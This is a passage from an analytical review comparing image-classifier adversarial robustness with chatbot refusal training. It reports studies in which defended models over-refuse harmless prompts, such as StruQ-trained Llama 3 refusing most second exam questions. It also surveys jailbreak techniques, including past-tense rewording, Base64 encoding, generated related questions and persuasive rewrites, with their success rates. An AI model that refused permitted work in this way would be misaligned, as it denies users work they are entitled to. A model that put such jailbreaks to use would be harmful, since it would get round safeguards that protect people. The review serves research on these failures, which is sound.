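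For the largest-change norm, the counts were only five of ten and six of ten, about what we would expect if the training had no effect. This is a problem for this explanation because most adversarial training uses that norm.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared performance on simulated corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, and on ObjectNet, which breaks it. Adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary networks under corruptions, but a smaller share on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that lower ordinary accuracy cannot explain the ObjectNet result. But comparing these shares is a crude way to adjust for accuracy, because ordinary networks with lower accuracy may also keep a smaller share of it. The correlation that Taori and colleagues found on ObjectNet, using effective robustness, supports the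 same conclusion but is weak.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) limit the explanation further in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They find that training with largest-change perturbations reduces reliance on a misleading feature when that feature matches the label only moderately often. It can do so even when the match is very strong, if the true feature easily separates the classes. Adversarial training therefore need not increase reliance on misleading cues, but the evidence comes from mathematical analysis and synthetic data, so it does not show how often real photographs meet these conditions.

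### Changes that should alter the answer

Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer when an image changes slightly, but sometimes the answer should change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied networks that ignore changes that alter the true label, a fault they call excessive invariance. They constructed images that look like entirely different things to a person, yet an ImageNet network gave each of the 1,000 categories exactly the same probability for every image. These networks had no adversarial training, so Lp training did not cause their fault. Jacobsen and colleagues trace it to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the label but not for using the rest.

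Lp training can make a network worse at noticing changes that alter an image's correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, within a fixed limit and asked 40 people to label the results. Changing about 20 pixels in these images can turn a 3 into a 5. One network had been mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly when every pixel can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits that a program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays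 right for every image within the limit.

Among the digits that people labeled differently after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an undefended network agreed with people's new labels on 33%. A network adversarially trained with the same limit agreed on none. Networks trained with limits below 0.1 were also more vulnerable than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, even when each pixel can change by 0.4. A network can use this feature to do well on both the test set and the attacks, though no person would identify an 8 that way. When they added small rotations and shifts to the training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still agreed with them less often than the undefended network did.

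Excessive invariance probably explains little of the failure under natural shifts. The ImageNet networks were trained with limits of 4/255 or 8/255, a tenth or less of the MNIST limits. Changes that small seldom turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear on complex images once someone can train strongly robust networks for them. Excessive invariance is still a reason to question the word "narrowness", because in these cases the Lp ball included changes that the network should not have learned to ignore. Over-refusal in chatbots is a comparable error.

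### Training against several kinds of attack

If the set of perturbations was too narrow, the obvious remedy is to add more kinds. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) first measured how far training on one kind of attack carries over to others. It used 100 ImageNet categories and six attacks that the networks had not trained on, including elastic warping and fog and snow patterns optimized to cause mistakes. A score of 100 means a network withstands an attack as well as networks trained against that attack. The training limits below are in steps on the 256-step color scale.

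| Largest-change limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on largest-change attacks | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on one narrow kind of attack tripled the networks' score on attacks not used in training, so Lp training can improve robustness beyond the Lp ball. But when the training limit rose past about 4 to 8 steps, scores on the training attack kept improving while scores on the other attacks fell. Someone who tested only with largest-change attacks would have picked the network trained with a limit of 16 and missed the decline.

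Training under the Euclidean norm did better, averaging 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. It helped a great deal against all of them except fog, as the frequency explanation would predict. Kang and colleagues then trained on both norms together, which took twice as much computation but raised the average only to 50.9.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested whether a network can at least withstand all the attacks it trains on. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could choose between a perturbation with a limit on the largest change to any pixel value (L∞) and one with a limit on the total size of all the changes (L1). A network trained only on L∞ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose. Training on both types raised the latter figure to 61.1%. If resisting one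 type did not conflict with resisting the other, a single network could have reached at most 66.2%.

The wider set brought a large improvement on the attacks it included, with a loss of about five points. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the conflict can be much worse. They describe a simple classification problem in which resisting L∞ attacks and resisting L1 attacks require different features, and no classifier can beat guessing on average across the two.

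Attackers could still get around training on a wider set of perturbations. One network was trained on perturbations bounded by their largest change to any pixel and on small rotations and shifts of the image, but not on combinations of the two. It classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

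Handwritten digits provide the clearest case of a network fitting the perturbation set itself. Most pixels in MNIST are pure black, so a network can defeat perturbations that change each pixel only slightly by ignoring any brightness below a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of their network had learned to do this. Ford and colleagues tested an earlier adversarially trained network that seems to use the same trick, and the threshold was a handicap under other changes. The network got 78.2% of digits right under random noise, while an ordinary network got 96.9%. When noise turned a fifth of the pixels black, the adversarially trained network got 27.5% and the ordinary one got 81.4%.

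### Lost accuracy and limited data

Adversarial training may have failed partly because it made the network a worse classifier in general. In the results of Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 17 points under fog and by 9 points on unaltered pictures, so this general decline could account for about half of the loss under fog.

The two causes are hard to separate, because the choice of perturbations may have caused the lost accuracy. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that training a network to remove high-frequency features also considerably reduces its performance on clean images. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail has less information to use when that detail is reliable. AdvProp is a partial check because it avoided most of the loss in ordinary accuracy but still produced hardly any transfer to new photographs.

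A shortage of data more plausibly explains failures inside the perturbation set. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on their training images but did far worse on test images. Ford and colleagues found a similar gap with random noise. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. These networks had partly memorized their training sets, and more images might have helped.

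It is less clear whether more images would have helped outside the set. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained on about a billion images, without adversarial training. It averaged 19.0 on the six unforeseen attacks, compared with 13.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. AugMix's random edits raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no new images. Variety helped more than quantity here, as it seems to have for CLIP. Neither result shows how a billion images would affect a network that also had adversarial training.

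### How much of step 2 survives

The evidence supports a weaker version of step 2, that the choice of perturbations was one cause of the poor transfer. The best evidence is that different choices gave different results. AutoAugment's varied edits helped with nearly every corruption, L2 training transferred better than L∞ training, and training on a second attack greatly improved networks that had almost no robustness to it. Lost accuracy was another cause. None of these experiments changed only the perturbation set, held ordinary accuracy and data fixed, and then tested on natural shifts, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

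The permitted changes were a poor match for the changes that mattered, which describes the problem more accurately than "narrowness" does. Fog-like noise and a second Lp norm both brought new changes into training, but the noise made networks worse at handling fog, and the extra norm added almost no protection against unforeseen attacks. On MNIST, the Lp ball was too wide. Training rewarded the network for relying on whatever the permitted changes could not disturb, which was sometimes the object and sometimes a background, a brightness threshold or a count of bright pixels.

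This version supports the argument about chatbots less than the original did. The frequency explanation concerns images and has no obvious counterpart in a written request, but the more general mechanism does not depend on images. Refusal training could teach a model to rely on a feature of wording that happens to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The image results make this a reasonable worry, but they do not show how often it happens in language models.

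## What a threat model covers and what it leaves out

To see where a chatbot's training could go wrong as the image networks' did, it helps to keep four things apart:

- the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do
- the training cases, which developers use to build the defense
- the test cases, which they use to measure it
- the wanted property, which is what people actually need the system to do

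In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the threat model includes the whole set S of permitted changes, but the network trains only on the changes that an attack program finds and is later tested only on those that a tester's attack finds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore treats a test with any fixed attacker as a stand-in for the true worst case. Such a test is informative only if that attacker would probably find a failure when one exists. The attackers used in these tests were often too weak. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defenses that later work showed to be less robust than first reported.

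### Two defenses that missed the wanted property

Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits even when an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. By mid-2018 nobody had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts. The training and test cases both matched the threat model, and the network did well on them. Gilmer and colleagues then changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. A person could still read the digits, but the attack worked every time. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network, usually caused an error within about six tries.

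*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a comparable failure in o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training. The model was given two requests for the same technical figures, which someone could use to set off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It refused the request that made this aim plain but fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. Yuan and colleagues say refusal training is effective against openly malicious requests, so o3 succeeded if its threat model includes only users who reveal their purpose. But the figures are just as dangerous when the user hides that purpose. A single pair of prompts doesn't show how often this failure happens.

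A defense can also fail by blocking too much. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two training methods meant to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Both methods score well on standard attack tests. The researchers applied one of them, StruQ, to Meta's Llama 3. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, the defended model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model.

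An unrelated second task at the end of a prompt looks much like an injection, so some of those refusals may be what the training intended. That can't explain another of their experiments, in which inserting one word common in attacks, such as "override", into a harmless prompt raised the refusal rate by up to 50%. Similar technical words had no such effect. These models had learned to rely on wording that happened to separate the attacks from the harmless examples, much as some image networks had relied on backgrounds.

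### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort threat models into five kinds by what the attacker may submit. In two of them, the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and must alter it, either indistinguishably or in ways that preserve its content. In the other three, the attacker can start from any input.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
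| Indistinguishable change | The given input, with changes that a person cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | The given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
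| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

In the pay-per-view example, a pirate has to get past a program that compares online streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate can't switch to a different match, because the audience wants this one, but can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the match. Real pirates already make such changes, and a defense against invisible changes does little to stop them.

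Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make a changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Subtlety often helps attackers, but they can usually succeed without it. Papers often used the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that people wouldn't notice, yet a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

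Language models mostly face the kinds of attackers listed at the bottom of the table. Someone trying to get around refusal training can write any text and has no original prompt to preserve. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak robustness, lets attackers revise their prompts repeatedly and, in one setting, inspect the model's weights. It doesn't let them retrain the model, see its training data or write the opening of its answer.

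A filter that reads incoming requests is similar to a spam filter. The attacker has to get the text past the filter, but the main model still has to understand it, so the input is content-constrained. If the developer's staff also review conversations, the text has to look innocent to them too.

In prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of the input. The attacker in *LocalAlign* (2026) has full control of the untrusted data but cannot change the developer's instructions or the user's command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls a similar threat model standard and adds that the attacker knows the defense and adapts to it. The attacker can write anything in the untrusted data, such as an email or web page, unless a person will also read it and might become suspicious.

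Step 3 of the argument uses "narrow" in a different sense from step 1. In the image research, the threat model itself was narrow. For chatbots, the threat model is broad, but the training and test cases are a small sample from it. A chatbot that gives in to a new jailbreak has therefore failed within its threat model, unlike an Lp-robust network that misreads a foggy photograph, because fog is outside the Lp threat model.

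### Average-case reliability and worst-case security

Researchers who work on Lp robustness can object that they were studying a security property and that nobody promised it would help with foggy images or sketches. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule behind this objection. If a defense's stated limit is a Euclidean change of 1.5, an attack has to stay within that limit to count as breaking the defense. Attacks that exceed the limit may still be useful research.

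This is correct about the formal claims, though some researchers had hoped for more. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that the 2014 panda paper treated Lp attacks as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. Carlini and colleagues themselves list a benefit beyond security. They write that if a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen random events won't either.

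Whether that inference works depends on the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines the average case for a distribution C of changes, such as blur and fog, as

E over c from C [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

This is the share of images x for which the classifier f still gives the correct label y, averaged over the changes. For the worst case over a set S, an image counts only if f gets it right under every change in S:

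P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S )

A perfect worst-case score on S guarantees a perfect average score only over changes drawn from S. The argument about random events therefore holds only when the changes they cause are in S.

A good average-case score doesn't guarantee security. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker searching for one may find it quickly.

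But a poor average-case score is itself a security problem. Ford and colleagues wrote that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust to average-case corruptions. In the simplest example, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, adversarial training made this attack easier by cutting a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 48%.

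Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much the number of errors matters. He argued that for security it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to the conditions they expect. The same ResNet-50 shows how this works. Under Lp attack it averaged 47% with adversarial training and 21% without it. If a share q of all images comes from such attackers and the rest are ordinary, their overall accuracies are

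- with adversarial training: 48(1 − q) + 47q
- without it: 76(1 − q) + 21q

The two are equal when q = 28/54, or about 52%. If all errors are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when attackers send more than half of the images. The threshold would be much lower for a system in which one successful attack is a disaster and ordinary mistakes do little harm. The threshold also depends on the defense, and Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison in which one defense was worthwhile once attackers sent 7.1% of the inputs.

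The objection shows that Lp researchers didn't break a promise, but it does little to weaken the argument about AI safeguards, because it relies on that argument's conclusion that success on a set of cases is weak evidence about anything outside the set.

Average-case and worst-case performance are harder to separate for a widely used chatbot, because with so many requests some users will run into rare failures without looking for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad behavior, then projected how the highest of these probabilities would rise as the number of queries grew. This let them predict the appearance of such behaviors for up to a thousand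 times as many queries as they had tested.

The distinction still matters for judging progress. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsafe behavior outside the training distribution and vulnerability to jailbreaks as separate problems. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that developers may be reducing average-case failures but see barely any improvement in the worst case.

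### Why jailbreaks have no natural bound

Rando and colleagues argue that securing language models is harder than the Lp problem, which researchers have not solved either. One reason is that success is harder to define. A program can check whether an attack made an image classifier give the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is harmful, and harmful text has no formal definition. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and attackers may be able to fool them. People who aren't experts also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

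The attacks themselves are also hard to bound. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image. If someone replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so researchers need a rule that keeps the altered picture a cat. The Lp ball was such a rule, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as a way to extend a known label to nearby images without asking a person to label them. A chatbot, by contrast, should never give out instructions for a nerve agent, whatever the prompt, so an attack's distance from some original prompt is irrelevant.

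For images, Mądry and colleagues searched a defined set for the worst case and trained on it. Developers can't do the same for chatbots because they have neither a bound nor a measurable goal. Text also consists of separate symbols, so a search program can't improve a prompt by tiny steps as it can an image. Search programs often aim for a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with words of agreement. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do, and that defenses that train on attacks mostly use known ones.

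Some researchers think language models should be easier to defend than image classifiers, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can break a harmful request into harmless questions. This reply is convincing for information that someone can assemble from pieces, but less so where the harm lies in one specific output, such as an abusive message to a named person.

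Robustness inside the Lp ball is necessary for security, because an attacker with more freedom can still choose to make only tiny changes. Carlini and colleagues defend research on Lp attacks partly for this reason. But such robustness is not sufficient, as the background attack on handwritten digits showed. It is a fair requirement only when the ball is small enough that the correct label never changes inside it, which was not true of the largest limits that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

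Jailbreak researchers have no agreed minimum of this kind. A secure chatbot would have to resist everything on a list of known jailbreaks, but a developer can train on those jailbreaks one by one. An Lp ball contains far too many points to train on individually.

### Attempts to restore a bound

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit the attacker to text that could plausibly occur. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens, which are words or pieces of words, appears in a collection of a trillion tokens. For any eight tokens in a row, they then calculate

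perplexity = ( product of 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) over the seven pairs )^(1/7)

where P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) is the estimated probability that token wₙ follows token wₙ₋₁. Rare pairs raise the perplexity, so gibberish scores high. They set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, and a jailbreak counts only if it stays below the limit.

This limit applies to the text itself, whereas an Lp ball limits the text's distance from an original prompt. It is close to non-suspicious input in the table of attacker freedoms, and it allows a person to ask for something harmful in fluent English. The limit made attacks only slightly less successful. The strongest of the five attacks that Boreiko and colleagues tested succeeded 89% of the time on average across ten models without the limit, and 82% after they adapted it to stay within the limit. They still needed a judge to decide which answers were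 harmful, and they note that a perfect judge would amount to solving the jailbreak problem.

Others have tried to prove guarantees for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees safety for every variant of a prompt that changes no more than a set number of tokens. In its experiments on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But the guarantee again covers only a ball around a prompt, and a request reworded from beginning to end would usually be outside it.

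*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines an earlier guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. The guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters change. In practice the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, so the paper replaces the assumption with a probabilistic one. Rando and colleagues favor research on small, well-defined problems like these to measure progress. For protecting a deployed chatbot, though, a guarantee is useful only to the extent that the set of attacks it covers is realistic.

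### Expected inputs and forbidden outputs

Developers can define a safeguard by the outputs it forbids, so they don't have to bound the inputs. An Lp ball, a list of jailbreaks and a collection of injected commands all describe inputs that developers expect. A rule against giving detailed instructions for making a weapon applies however someone asks for them.

Yuan and colleagues make this distinction in explaining why OpenAI changed its training. Refusal training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful, mainly from the user's apparent intent. The new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer. One score between 0 and 1 measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy (s) and another measures how helpful it is (h). The model's reward is their product:

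r = h · s

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a fully helpful answer that seriously violates the policy gets 1 × 0 = 0 (the helpfulness scores here are invented). A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a general explanation without the dangerous details might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This rewards the model for giving as much help as the policy allows.

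Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version with safe-completion training was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the others. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the figures that o3 had given in response to the engineering-style request. But the prompts came from real users rather than a search for the model's weaknesses, so these results mainly measure average-case reliability.

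Specifying the output makes the rule broad, but the model learns to apply it from a finite and possibly narrow set of prompts, so it may apply the rule badly to unfamiliar ones. Filters that check a chatbot's answers apply the same kind of rule from outside the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift toward judging outputs, although its own method still divides requests into those to answer and those to refuse.

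Forbidden outputs are easiest to define when they are actions. Rando and colleagues note that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, such as making an agent send an email without permission, and a program can check whether the agent sent it. Harmful text is harder to define, and a rule applied to one answer at a time can miss a user who splits a dangerous question into parts.

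## Refusal training when harmful requests are worded differently

People word harmful requests in many ways that a chatbot's developers never trained it on, often without trying to get around its refusals. They may ask a question or give a command, write in English or Spanish, or refer to last year or next week. These differences are the closest counterpart to the natural shifts in the image research, because nobody chooses them to make the model fail. If refusal training teaches a model what makes a request harmful, these differences should have little effect on whether it refuses.

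### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks succeed, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin the answer can leave the model no natural way to refuse. One such instruction made GPT-4 comply with 22% of 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing. When the requested opening would have suited a refusal equally well, GPT-4 complied with 6%.

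The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model first learns from a huge variety of text, but its safety training covers much less, so it can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a code that computers use to send files as plain letters and digits. The most effective Base64 version of the requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. It worked only 3% of the time on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model could not read the code. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't solve the problem, because larger models gain new abilities that safety training must also cover.

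Mismatched generalization resembles the image case. A network trained on photographs does badly on sketches because it has seen few of them, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests in plain English may not refuse them in code. Competing objectives has no close counterpart in an ordinary classifier, which is trained for only one objective. The two systems also fail differently. The image network doesn't recognize the panda in the drawing, whereas the chatbot has to interpret the request correctly to give a harmful answer.

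People don't write in Base64 by accident, so these results say little about ordinary variation. Two studies from 2024 come closer.

### Requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request 20 times as a question about how people had done such a thing in the past, without using the target model's answers to improve the versions. The attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged the answer to any version harmful. The table gives success rates for some of the models, including R2D2, which its developers had adversarially trained against one kind of automated attack.

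| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |

The 20 tries don't account for most of the effect. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense version was enough for 57% of the requests.

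The rewriting changed the tense and also turned commands into questions about what other people do. The future-tense versions partly control for this. They worked on GPT-4o for 61% of the requests, so the change to questions may account for much of the effect on that model. They hardly worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the past tense itself caused the effect there.

GPT-4o resisted an older attack well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested strings of text that a search program had optimized on another model, this time with Llama-3 70B as the judge. The strings worked for 47% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o. With the same judge, past-tense wording worked for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI had done about the older attack did not help against past-tense requests.

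The 88% is probably too high as a measure of harm. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several judging methods on 330 GPT-4o mini answers that were not refusals, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and on topic. About 40% of the answers that the past-tense study's method judged successful met this standard. That figure can't be applied directly to the past-tense results, because *JailMeter* ran the method with a weaker judge than GPT-4 and most of its answers came from other kinds of jailbreak. But it is a good reason to prefer the lower figures in the last column.

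Some of the answers may also have been legitimate. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models on past-tense requests, one of which asked about tactics for promoting racism. Claude Opus 4 answered with a historical list that included segregation laws and propaganda. OpenAI counted this as a failure, but a history student could reasonably ask the same question. Unlike an ordinary natural shift in images, the change of tense arguably changed the correct response. Other answers are harder to excuse. When asked about what restaurant owners used to do, OpenAI's o4-mini gave detailed advice on deceiving a health inspector.

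### Related questions written by a language model

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) made a wider range of changes to the same 100 requests. A model without safety training wrote 100 answers to each request. For each harmful answer, GPT-4o then wrote ten questions that the answer would fit, which produced about 1,000 different questions per request. GPT-4o's instructions did not mention getting around safety training, and it had no feedback from the model under test.

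At least one of these questions got a harmful answer from GPT-4 for 82% of the requests, and from GPT-3.5 for 93%. A similar number of plain paraphrases did so for 41% of the requests with GPT-4 and 66% with GPT-3.5. To rule out flukes, a question counted only if the model answered it harmfully in at least three of four tries.

Each of these percentages depends on the worst result among about 1,000 questions, so it isn't an error rate. A model that gave a harmful answer to one question in 500, at random, would fail this test for 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86% of the requests. Addepalli and colleagues also report how many questions per request got a harmful answer in a second experiment, which asked each question once. Dividing those numbers by 1,000 gives the averages below.

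| Model | Original requests | Paraphrases, average | Related questions, average | Requests with at least one successful related question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 26.4% | 12.3% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 35.7% | 9.5% | 97% |

On average, the new wordings raised failure rates much less than the last column suggests. Paraphrasing hardly changed the failure rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o's rose from zero to a few percent. By comparison, most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The averages may understate the chatbots' failures, because some of the related questions may have been harmless, and a harmless answer to a harmless question counts as safe. Addepalli and colleagues also suspect that the newer models had trained on the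 original requests, which were public.

Refusal training carried over fairly well to an average rewording, but almost every request had some rewording that got through. The past-tense result is more worrying for ordinary use because a single try usually worked on GPT-4o.

Addepalli and colleagues define a natural prompt as one that could plausibly occur in the text that models learn from. Their questions are natural in style, and GPT-4o judged them more natural and direct than the output of several attack programs for 96% of the requests. ImageNetV2 meets a stricter standard, because people took its photographs for their own reasons and researchers collected them by ImageNet's original procedure. An equivalent test of refusal training would use a fresh sample of harmful questions from real users.

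Addepalli and colleagues instead generated their questions by showing a model a harmful answer. The questions picked up details from that answer, which they give as one reason the questions work. This is a mild synthetic shift by the definition used for images. The scoring is also closer to that of the video test, where one wrong frame made the whole set count as wrong, than to that of ImageNetV2.

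Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on ChatGPT prompts, whose origin is more like that of ImageNetV2. But those results have no matching score on the training cases, so they don't show how much performance dropped on real users' prompts.

The natural style of the related questions helped them get past SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes a prompt to disrupt any jailbreak in it. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of a leading attack program from 93% to 4%, but it cut the success rate of the related questions only from 95% to 82%.

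### How later models do

Both studies tested models that are now old. In OpenAI's tests from the summer of 2025, putting requests in the past tense still often worked against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It was also the most effective technique against Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, though these were robust overall. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better. The tests combined each of 60 forbidden questions with about 20 techniques, and an automated grader scored the answers. When OpenAI checked the grading by hand, it found that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

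Huang and colleagues then re-tested 11 jailbreak methods, including the past tense, on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models. The stricter scoring also lowered the rates for some methods, because answers that had drifted from the original request no longer counted as successes.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which has the most recent figures, tested an attack that rewrites a request once as a persuasive appeal, without feedback from the model. The attack succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful.

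A persuasive appeal changes a request differently than a past-tense question does, so these rates aren't directly comparable to the 57% for GPT-4o. They suggest that a single rewording now fails far more often than it succeeds. But newer versions aren't always safer, since the rate for Fable 5.1 was 18 times that for Fable 5.

Past-tense requests have become a less informative test of how well refusals generalize. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their results in July 2024 and found that a few hundred training examples are enough to fix this particular weakness. If a model released since then does well, its developers may have trained it on past-tense requests, or its refusals may generalize better, and we can't tell which from its score.

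### Other languages and tools

Refusal training appears to carry over better to other languages than to other tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024 in which preference training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest that a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way, but must represent the past and present tenses differently. If so, training a model to refuse a request in one language would also teach it to refuse translations of that request, but not versions in another tense.

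They did not test this explanation. Their results with OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer, point to a different one, that the models linked the request to harm but misclassified it as acceptable. In successful attacks, summaries of the reasoning often included a statement that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the models then treated it as a question about history and answered it.

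OpenAI's 2025 tests mostly support the finding on languages. Translation alone rarely worked against Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and o3 failed on only a few translations into languages that are rare in training data. But the Claude models seemed to resist some translations into languages such as Guarani only because they did not understand them. This protection disappears when a later model learns the language, just as GPT-4 lost the protection GPT-3.5 Turbo had from not understanding Base64.

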